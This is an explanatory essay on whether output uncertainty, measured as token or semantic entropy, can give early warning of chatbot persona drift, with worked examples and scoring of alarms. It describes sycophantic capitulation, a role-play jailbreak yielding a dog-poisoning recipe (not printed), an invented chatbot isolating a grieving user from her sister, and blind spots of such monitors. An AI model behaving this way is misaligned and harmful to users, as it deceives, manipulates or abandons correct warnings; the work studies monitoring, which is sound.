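# Output uncertainty as an early warning of persona drift in long conversations

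## What is persona drift, and what would count as an early warning?

Persona drift is the gradual movement of a chatbot's behaviour, over a conversation, away from its persona, the character it is supposed to keep. A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train the model further to reply as one character, the Assistant, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as helpful, honest and harmless. A business that deploys the model can add another persona on top of this one with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. A persona can be a single rule, such as "Always reply in French", which was used in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), or it can include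 a name, a job and a manner of speaking.

A model also computes probabilities as it writes, and software can use them to measure the uncertainty of each reply. If that uncertainty shifts before the behaviour visibly changes, the software could warn someone in time to intervene.

In an invented example, a seed company runs a chatbot called Wren, whose instructions call for brief, practical gardening advice in a plain tone. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. At turn 1, a customer asks why her tomato seedlings have gone leggy, and Wren recommends more light. The next ten turns are similar. At turn 12, she mentions that the garden was her father's and that he died in the spring. Wren's replies grow longer and warmer, which is reasonable. At turn 19, she asks whether Wren gets lonely between conversations. Wren hedges, then adds that the quiet can feel long. By turn 27, Wren is writing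 about "our garden" and has stopped mentioning soil. At turn 33, she says her sister wants her to get out more, and Wren answers that her sister has never understood the garden the way she and Wren do. At turn 36, she asks a plain question about potato blight and gets half a page of verse, signed with a different name. She tries a few more times and closes the window at turn 40.

Wren's persona drifts from about turn 19 to turn 35 and collapses at turn 36. Persona collapse is the point at which the model no longer behaves as its persona at all. During the drift, hardly any reply is much odder than the one before it, so a person reading along could easily miss the change.

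### Collapse, capitulation and jailbreak

Researchers mostly agree on the word "drift" but less on what a model drifts from. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes the personality that the provider specified as the starting point. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, start from an assigned role. They have models play students with attention-deficit symptoms, for use in testing educational software. A simulated student who becomes a tidy, attentive helper has drifted badly from that role. But Lu and colleagues measure distance from the default Assistant, so by their measure the same student may have returned to the starting point. A claim that uncertainty predicts drift therefore means little unless it specifies which persona the model was meant to keep.

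Collapse need not follow a slow slide. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a personal agent named Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which one day answered an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as somebody else. It also denied having direct access to Discord, the chat service on which the user was reading its reply. Fraile Navarro traced the incident to software that sent Paul's instructions only on the first turn of a session. When the user objected, normal conversation resumed, but normal conversation is weak proof that the persona is back. An agent can chat pleasantly and still, if someone asks who is speaking, give the name of the underlying model. Fraile Navarro accordingly separates a persona that is merely represented in the conversation's history from one that is enacted, meaning the one to which "I" refers. This matters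 for early warning because somebody has to date the collapse before anybody can call an alarm early. (The word has another use too. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) it means that a model has lost the capacity to keep personas apart, as a possible result of further training. No conversation has to go wrong for that.)

Capitulation is a smaller and more common failure in which the model drops a stated position because the user pushes back without new evidence. Suppose the customer had asked at turn 5 whether she could cook rhubarb leaves, Wren had correctly answered that they are poisonous, and she had replied that this didn't sound right. If Wren then withdrew the warning, it would have capitulated, though its tone could still be plain and practical and its persona intact. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally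 Load-Bearing Where Validation*, sort the outcomes of such an objection into four types. In a flip, the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one; in a hold, it keeps the correct answer. In an abandonment, it ends up committed to no clear answer, and in a recovery, it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. Grouping flips with abandonments would hide the difference between them, since a model that retreats to "I'm not sure" has not said the leaves are safe to eat.

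Capitulation without new evidence is usually called sycophancy, as *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) notes, though people also use that word for flattery and general agreeableness. Changing an answer is not always a fault. A user's doubt is slight evidence that the answer is wrong, and it should sway a model more when the model is unsure than when it is confident. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a model as complying with the user, rather than updating on evidence, if it gives way equally often whether it was unsure or confident. Uncertainty thus helps in judging whether a change of answer was reasonable, apart from any use as a warning.

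A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its training tells it to refuse. The customer asks Wren how to poison a neighbour's dog with garden chemicals, and Wren refuses. She then asks Wren to play a retired chemist with no scruples, and Wren gives her the recipe. Only the reply with the recipe counts as a failure. This jailbreak works by changing Wren's persona, so jailbreaks and persona drift can overlap. Lu and colleagues found three common routes to persona drift in their case studies: a single jailbreak message, slow escalation by the user over a long exchange, and conversations whose content causes drift without the user trying to cause it. The last two routes leave earlier turns to check for a warning, but a jailbreak in the opening message does not.

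### What the probabilities hold

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, including the system prompt, the user's messages and the unfinished reply. Software then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the reply ends. The reader sees only the chosen tokens, and the probabilities are lost unless someone records them.

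In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, a model sorts news headlines into four categories, answering with one word for each headline. For a headline about a new smartphone, it gives "Technology" a probability of almost 100%. For one about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gives "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. The one-word answers don't show that the model was less certain about the second headline. The interface reports these probabilities as natural logarithms, so 0 means certainty and −0.028 means 97.23%.

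At turn 19, when the customer asks about loneliness, Wren's reply might open with "I'm a gardening helper" because that opening had a 98% probability. Or the opening might have had a 52% probability, with "I do get lonely" at 48%. The transcript would read the same in both cases, even though in the second Wren was almost as likely to drop the persona. This is why the probabilities might provide a warning that the text does not.

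Probability can spread out for reasons other than persona drift. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that many continuations of a text are plausible, and a predictor has to divide its probability among them. A request for a poem, for example, allows more plausible continuations than a request for the boiling point of water. A concentrated distribution also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. As OpenAI warns, the probability measures certainty in the output, and a model can be certain and wrong.

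Two measures of this spread are common in the research. Token entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens, usually averaged over a reply. Semantic entropy measures how widely several sampled replies to the same input vary in meaning. Computing either one at each turn gives an uncertainty trajectory, which for Wren's conversation would be a series of forty numbers.

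### The hypothesis

The idea comes from work on made-up facts in single answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect "confabulations", which are wrong claims that are also arbitrary, so a different random draw would have produced a different claim. Asked about the target of a certain cancer drug, a model may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings exposes this inconsistency, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it does not expose an error the model repeats every time. This could be a serious limit for detecting persona drift, because a model that has settled into the wrong character may be quite consistent about it.

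*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of entropy from single answers to conversations. Its system intervenes when average token entropy rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next. This is meant to catch a model losing track of a task when the user gives the instructions piecemeal. The paper also calls this problem drift, though it does not involve a persona.

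Let *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₜ be the uncertainty values of the first *t* replies in a conversation where none of the failures at issue here has occurred by turn *t*. The hypothesis is that some feature of these values predicts failure after turn *t* better than the turn number, the topic or a reading of the text does. The feature might be the latest value, the change from the previous value, the slope over ten turns or the amount of fluctuation. The warning could be a fall in uncertainty as well as a rise.

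The second half of that statement matters most, because conversation length, topic and the text itself could also predict drift. If personas slip more as conversations get longer, and uncertainty also changes with length, then entropy will predict drift about as well as length alone does. Talk of grief may be both riskier for a persona and less predictable word by word than talk of seedlings, in which case an entropy monitor would only be detecting a change of topic, which could be done more simply. The text can also be checked directly. Leins and colleagues have language models rate each new stretch of conversation for how well the persona is holding up. A monitor that reads the text could have flagged Wren at turn 27 because of the phrase "our garden". Showing only that uncertainty adds something to these other predictors would still be useful, but it is a weaker claim.

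### Detection and prediction

An alarm at turn 37 of Wren's conversation would detect the collapse, which is already under way by then. Detection is useful, but an early warning has to predict the collapse before it begins, as an alarm at turn 30 would.

Drift has no sharp start, so an alarm can be both a prediction and a detection. The alarm at turn 30 predicts collapse, but it also detects drift that has been going on for ten turns. Whether it counts as early depends on which event the researchers define as the failure, and they need to define it before looking at the uncertainty values. In the capitulation example, uncertainty measured on the reply in which Wren withdraws the rhubarb warning counts as detection, however quickly the software computes it. A prediction would have to use values from before that reply.

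Researchers who study online arguments between people face a similar problem when they try to forecast whether a discussion will end in a personal attack. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) explains that this differs from ordinary classification because the attack may come at any point or never, so a forecaster has to choose after every comment between raising an alarm and waiting for more. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) uses a stricter check. It first measures its signals in the five turns just before a breakdown, then moves that window back to leave out the last one, two or three turns, which shows whether a signal appears early or only right before the breakdown.

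### Scoring an alarm

Suppose researchers score each of ten conversations by its largest jump in uncertainty between consecutive turns before any failure. An alarm goes off the first time a jump exceeds 0.45, a threshold they set beforehand using other conversations. All the numbers are invented.

| Conversation | Outcome | Score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails at turn 36 | 0.9 | turn 30 |
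| B | fails at turn 20 | 0.5 | turn 19 |
| C | sound | 0.7 | turn 12 |
| D | sound | 0.6 | turn 25 |
| E to J | sound | 0.4 or lower | none |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the score ranks a random failing case above a random sound one. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Two failing conversations, A and B, and eight sound ones make sixteen pairs of one failing and one sound conversation. A outscores all eight sound conversations and B outscores six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score that ranked every failing conversation above every sound one would give 1.0.

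The false-alarm rate is the share of sound conversations in which an alarm goes off, here two of eight, or 25%. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a real failure, here two of four, or 50%. The two are easy to confuse and they can come far apart, because precision depends on how common failure is:

precision = (share of failures caught × failure frequency) / (share of failures caught × failure frequency + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure frequency))

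If the same alarm is applied to 1,000 conversations of which 20 fail, it catches all 20 but also goes off in 245 of the 980 sound ones. Its precision drops to about 7.5%, while its AUROC can stay at 0.875. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) raised this problem in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, which concerns the scores hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. The same problem applies to tests that use equal numbers of failing and sound conversations. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), an early study of derailing discussions, lists its balanced data as a limitation for this reason.

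Lead time is the number of turns between an alarm and the failure it predicts. It is six for A and one for B, an average of 3.5. Kim and colleagues call the same quantity the horizon and average it over the failures that the system caught. Lead time can mislead on its own, because an alarm that goes off at turn 1 of every conversation has a long lead time. In hospital research, *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by defining a window in which staff could usefully act and counting alarms outside it as false. Papers also define a turn differently. Li and colleagues call a single message a turn and a message with its reply a round, whereas the "two-turn exchange" of Aamir and Bin Adil contains two user messages and two replies. A lead time of six turns can therefore mean either six or three chances to step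 in, depending on the definition.

The table also doesn't account for conversation length. A sound conversation that runs to turn 60 has three times as many turns in which to set off an alarm as one that fails at turn 20, so the longest sound conversations will collect false alarms simply because they last longer. Gadhoumi and colleagues had the same problem with patients whose stays varied in length. For patients who never had an emergency, they took random stretches of the record, each as long as the window in which an alarm would have counted as true, and checked how often an alarm fell inside.

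## How is a model's output uncertainty measured?

The cheapest measure is token entropy, because it uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at one position in a reply, the entropy at that position is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that maximum is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats.

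Suppose Wren's reply at turn 19 can open in only two ways, each treated as a single token. If "I'm a gardening helper" has a probability of 98% and "I do get lonely" has 2%, the entropy is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02), or about 0.10 nats. If the split is 52% to 48%, the entropy is about 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two options. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely options, which is 1.1 in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

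A monitor needs one value per reply. The usual choice, which Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out as the standard approach, is the average over the reply's *T* tokens:

average token entropy = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*_T) / *T*

Averaging entropy over a reply can hide a single uncertain token. If 199 tokens of a 200-token reply have an entropy of 0.10 and one has 0.69, the average is 0.103 instead of 0.100, even though that one token may be where Wren keeps or drops the persona. Some researchers therefore use a weighted average that gives important tokens more influence. A monitor can also record the highest entropy in each reply.

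### What an API leaves out

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can read the probability of every possible next token. A business that uses a model through an API (the interface through which its software sends text and receives replies) sees only the probabilities the provider returns. OpenAI's API returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

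The entropy lost by counting only the top 20 tokens depends on how much probability falls outside them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a missing 1% can add at most about 0.16 nats, but a missing 30% can add up to 3.8. The loss is therefore worst where the model is least certain. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't help, because the entropy then can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The loss may be small when monitoring for slight changes in fairly predictable text, but it could cut off the peak in entropy during a sudden collapse into odd text.

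Many current models return less than this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in extra text before they answer. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that log probabilities aren't available for reasoning models. Users in the thread got them from several GPT-5 models by switching reasoning off, though some of these models returned errors when users requested log probabilities for more than one token per position. This workaround seems unavailable for GPT-6.1 Sol, because its reasoning can't be switched off, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*.

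Google's Gemini models have a similar gap. Dong (2025) announced log probabilities for them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. But a developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that the two newer models do not return them, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does.

If the API returns only the chosen token's probability, the average of −ln *p* over the chosen tokens gives a rough, noisier estimate of the average entropy, provided the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the API returns no probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) suggests two substitutes. The operator can generate many replies and count how often each next token appears, or run the finished reply through a separate open-weight model and use that model's probabilities.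 The second method takes little compute, but it measures the separate model's uncertainty. That model may give low probabilities to tokens that Wren's model rated as very likely, merely because the two models write differently.

### Semantic entropy

Even when every probability is available, token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the next word has a 60% probability of being "raise", 30% of being "cut" and 10% of being "hold". The entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be the same if the three words were "raise", "increase" and "lift", although the model would then predict a rate increase whichever word it chose.

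*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the two that mean Paris gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

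The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same input. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, changing nothing between them except the random draw.
2. Group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The test takes the question into account, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything about France.
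3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and take the entropy over the groups.

Written out, with *P*(*c*) as the total probability of the replies *s* that share meaning *c*:

*P*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*s*), summed over the replies *s* in *c*

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*), summed over the meanings

A second language model does the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to judge entailment. They checked it against 300 generated answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues preferred to use GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model. They also introduced a discrete version that needs no probabilities from the model, so it works with an API that returns only text. It takes the share of sampled replies in a group as that group's probability, and it performed about as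 well as the original in their tests.

Suppose the software samples ten replies to the question about loneliness. Seven say that Wren is a program and doesn't get lonely, two say that the quiet can feel long, and one says that Wren doesn't know. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30.

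In tests on trivia, biology and arithmetic questions, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the same kind of samples without grouping them by meaning reached 0.691. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on ten models and eight sets of questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the standard form of semantic entropy did worse than a plain average over the tokens of one reply on all eight sets, so grouping by meaning doesn't guarantee a better detector. Both studies tested for factual errors in single answers, so neither shows how well these measures detect persona drift.

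### Grouping open-ended replies

Grouping works best when each reply makes a single claim. Even then, the right level of detail can be unclear. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The grouping step put the year and the full date in different groups, so the method wrongly flagged a correct answer.

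Semantic entropy is much harder to interpret in ordinary conversation. When the customer says that her father died in the spring, ten sampled replies might all be kind, brief and in character. One offers condolences, another asks what he liked to grow, and a third suggests planting a rose. No reply entails another, so each gets its own group and the semantic entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The value is high because the message allows many good replies, and it doesn't show whether the persona has drifted.

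Farquhar and colleagues had the same difficulty with biographies written by GPT-4. They noted that if they regenerated a sentence, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. They instead split each biography into separate factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This works for claims about a person's birthplace, but much of what Wren writes to a grieving customer isn't a factual claim.

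A fixed test question avoids much of this trouble. After each turn, the software copies the conversation, adds a question such as "Do you have feelings about this customer?", samples ten short answers and deletes the copy. The customer never sees the test, and it doesn't affect the real conversation. The answers are short enough to group, and because the question never changes, a different entropy at turn 30 can't be due to a different question. This matters because some questions produce less entropy than others whatever the state of the model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that yes-or-no questions generally have low semantic entropy because they allow so few meanings.

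A side branch measures uncertainty only about what its question covers. If the question is "Who are you?", Wren may answer "a gardening assistant" ten times out of ten at turn 33, even right after telling the customer that her sister doesn't understand the garden. The question may also interrupt the drift, because a sudden formal question could prompt a more formal answer than the customer would have received. Several test questions, each about a different part of the persona, would reduce the first risk but not the second, and each would need its own set of samples.

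### Cheaper estimates

Measuring semantic entropy normally takes five to ten extra replies for each input. Kossen and colleagues built a probe that needs no extra replies once it is trained. The probe is a simple formula that predicts semantic entropy from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. To train it, they recorded the hidden state for one reply to each question, sampled ten more replies, calculated the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. Training sets a weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the two labels.

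The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. These scores measure how well the probes reproduce semantic entropy, not how well they predict failures. The probes detected wrong answers almost as well as the methods that sample ten replies. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, they did better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, with an average AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher.

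The probes worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the reply began. An early-warning monitor could therefore estimate the uncertainty at turn 19 before Wren starts writing, and the operator could hold the reply back. But probes require access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs seldom provide. Kossen and colleagues also trained theirs on factual questions, and the probes' very high scores on one set of biology questions probably came partly from recognising yes-or-no questions. A probe trained on chat could similarly learn to recognise sad conversations.

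*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each sampled reply. If two sampled replies agree, the discrete formula gives a semantic entropy of 0, even though two replies are too few to be sure. The paper instead uses Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of possible ways to divide probability among meanings and updates it as replies come in. With three possible meanings and no initial preference among them, two matching replies give an expected entropy of 0.78 nats, and ten give 0.47. The full method also uses other prompts to estimate how many meanings to expect, and it treats the probability of each sampled reply as a minimum for the probability of its meaning. A single reply with a probability of 95% is therefore enough to show that entropy is low.

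On average, this method needed 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the discrete version, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five. The method can also stop sampling early on easy inputs and continue on hard ones. It suits short answers to a test question better than full chat replies, because the probability of a long reply is too small to set a useful minimum. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole reply is less than one in a billion.

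The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani and colleagues needs only the one reply that the user receives. It uses a reference collection of token entropies from sound replies. Let *F*(*z*) be the share of tokens in that collection with an entropy of *z* or less. The score combines the average entropy of the new reply with its highest:

score = √( *F*(average entropy) × *F*(highest entropy) )

If the average is at the 70th percentile of the reference collection and the highest value is at the 99th, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83. The score includes the highest value to detect a single uncertain token that the average would hide. An operator without labelled replies can build the reference collection from all past replies, as long as few of them are faulty.

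Across 80 combinations of model and question set, the version without labels did not differ significantly from semantic entropy and several other methods that need far more computation. It improved only slightly on simpler single-reply measures. In the detailed results for Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 and was never more than about 0.02 above that of a plain average. Villani and colleagues built the reference collection from the same 500 replies on which they then tested the score, and they used only short-answer questions.

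Long replies are also a problem, because the more tokens a reply has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is highly uncertain. If token entropies are independent, as the paper's theory assumes, the highest entropy in a sound reply falls on average at the 91st percentile of the reference collection when the reply has 10 tokens, and at the 99.5th when it has 200. *F*(highest entropy) is therefore close to 1 for nearly every chat reply, sound or not, and the score depends almost entirely on the average entropy.

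### The cost over 100 turns

Suppose a conversation has 100 turns, with 50 tokens in each user message and 200 in each reply. The model's replies total 20,000 tokens. The table gives estimates of how many more tokens each method adds, assuming each answer to a test question is 20 tokens long.

| Method | Extra tokens written | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | none | token probabilities |
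| Calibrated Entropy Score | none | token probabilities, a reference collection |
| Semantic entropy probe | none | hidden states, prior training |
| Semantic entropy, ten full replies per turn | 200,000 | text only |
| The same with Bayesian estimation | about 118,000 | reply probabilities, sample prompts |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers to one test question per turn | 20,000 | text only |
| The same with Bayesian estimation | about 11,800 | reply probabilities, sample prompts |

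Sampling full replies therefore makes the model write eleven times as much text as it otherwise would, while asking a single test question doubles the amount. The Bayesian figures assume that the 41% saving in samples, measured on short factual answers, also applies to conversation. Grouping ten replies adds 9 to 45 comparisons per turn, depending on how much the replies differ, but a small model can make these comparisons quickly.

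Reading takes more computation than writing in a long conversation, because the model has to process the whole history before each reply. Over 100 turns, this comes to about 1.2 million tokens of reading, and ten side branches per turn would add another 12 million if the model reprocessed the history for each one. Most of this processing is avoidable. OpenAI's API, for example, lets a programmer mark the end of a stretch of text so that later requests can reuse the work already done on it. Measuring only every fifth turn would cut the added processing by 80%, but it could delay an alarm by up to four turns, which may be most of the lead time.

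### From single values to a trajectory

A single value is hard to interpret because the normal level differs between conversations. A persona that writes verse has higher token entropy than one that gives planting dates. An uncertainty trajectory lets the monitor look for change instead, and four features are simple to compute from the values *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₜ:

- The change from the last turn is *u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁. ERGO resets a conversation when this gets too large.
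- The slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the last several values.
- Kendall's tau measures whether later values tend to be higher, whatever the size of the difference. It compares every pair of turns. If the later value is higher in *C* pairs and lower in *D*, then tau is (*C* − *D*) divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.
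- Comparison with the conversation's own first turns gives (*u*ₜ − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the average of those early values and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

Suppose the first five values in a conversation are 0.30, 0.34, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.36. The features would be very different if the sixth value were 0.90 rather than 0.40. The comparison with early turns uses the first three values.

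| Feature | Sixth value 0.40 | Sixth value 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the last turn | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Slope per turn | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviations above the early average | 4.0 | 28.0 |

Tau is identical in both columns because it ignores the size of the jump. This keeps one extreme value from dominating the result, but it also makes tau a poor detector of sudden collapse. The comparison with early turns can exaggerate a jump. Here, the rise to 0.40 comes out as four standard deviations only because the first three values happened to be close together. A longer baseline would be steadier, but monitoring could not start until it was complete. If an opening message has already changed the persona, the baseline reflects the changed persona instead of the original.

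Random variation is a serious problem for sampled measures. Suppose that Wren's answers to a test question have one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that these rates never change. Ten sampled answers will all have the same meaning 35% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of 0. They will split nine to one 39% of the time, giving 0.33, and eight to two 19% of the time, giving 0.50. An alarm that goes off whenever semantic entropy rises by more than 0.45 in one turn would therefore go off by chance on about one turn in eleven. Slope and tau combine several turns, which makes them less sensitive to this variation but slower to react.

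### Consistent errors

All these measures miss errors that a model makes consistently. Ten sampled answers with the same mistake have a semantic entropy of 0, just as ten correct answers would. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. Villani and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their score, which can't work if the entropies of wrong answers look like those of right ones.

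Ma and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing information from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 8 produce the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1, about 88% and 12%. Their measure, Semantic Energy, keeps the overall level by averaging the logits of the chosen tokens and reversing the sign, so that higher values mean more uncertainty. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, Semantic Energy reached an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy was necessarily at 0.5, the level of guessing. This is still weak, and the measure requires access to logits. It also may not transfer from one model to another, because standard training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

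Pesaranghader and Li recommend checking calibration instead, meaning whether answers given with 92% confidence, for example, are right 92% of the time. This can reveal that a model is generally overconfident, but it requires many answers already marked right or wrong, and it can't identify which reply in a live conversation is wrong.

The blind spot would matter less if a model were uncertain when it first went wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested this on long factual answers, in which one made-up claim often leads to another. Token entropy rose sharply at the first made-up claim but fell by half within a single token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Once the false claim is part of the text, the model can continue from it as fluently as from a true one.

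Chakrabarti then compared semantic entropy on the first false claim in a run and on the false claims directly after it. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858, so semantic entropy was a weaker signal of error for most of the false claims.

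Chakrabarti's term for this, "blindness", is too strong for a drop of about a third. Both sets of claims compared are false, so the comparison doesn't show how well semantic entropy still separates the later ones from true claims. The errors also follow one another within a single answer, not over the turns of a conversation. But if persona drift works in the same way, uncertainty would peak when Wren first hints at being lonely and could be back to normal by the time it writes about "our garden". A monitor that averages over whole replies, or measures only every fifth turn, could easily miss that peak.

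## How far do models drift in long conversations?

Much of the early evidence on persona drift comes from chatbots talking to each other. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave two copies of Llama 2 70B different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds. One copy might have to answer in French while the other had to sound joyful. To check the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced the message it had just received with a test question, such as what a tourist does in London, and generated a new answer. A short program then scored this answer from 0 to 1 by estimating how much of it was in French.

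Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, the average score fell as the rounds progressed. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift was caused by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights always add up to 1, so new text can reduce the system prompt's share. In twelve conversations with a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, that share stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which they call attention decay. Their plot covers one of the model's many attention heads, and they write that it shows only that decay and drift occur together. Artificially raising the system prompt's share did help the model keep its persona, but this might help even if something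 other than attention decay caused the drift.

They also worked out the geometry of a simplified model's internal representations, which stay within a narrow range while the model writes and spread out when a user adds unrelated text. This result concerns representations, not probabilities, so it doesn't show that uncertainty rises over a conversation.

Later work confirmed that personas drift, but some of the drift in these self-chats depends on how the software presents the conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) relabelled the history so that each model could tell its own messages from its partner's. Drift fell in all three models they tested, and human checkers found that the models no longer echoed each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes how models talking to each other can also settle into fixed patterns, so a self-chat may be a poor substitute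 for a conversation with a person.

Larger models can drift more than small ones. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models discuss 36 personal themes and fill in psychological questionnaires at three points. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 showed no significant change on 23 of 40 scales, compared with 6 for the 70-billion version and 7 for the 405-billion version. The larger models invented life stories and then built on them, whereas the small ones often answered that they were an AI, so the small models' stability came partly from not joining in.

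Long conversations can also worsen a model's performance in ways unrelated to a persona. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) studied conversations of more than 60 rounds. Models without an assigned persona at first followed general instructions better than models with one, but in long task-oriented conversations they declined to the same level. A monitor for persona drift would have to distinguish drift from this general decline.

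### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for drift inside the model. They used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. For every role, they averaged the model's activations (its hidden states) over the replies that a judge model accepted as in character. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

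*v* = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the other roles

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *v*, and high values are at the Assistant end. The axis also resembles the main direction along which the roles differ, which has reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of *v* to each model's activations as it wrote. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally said Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose.

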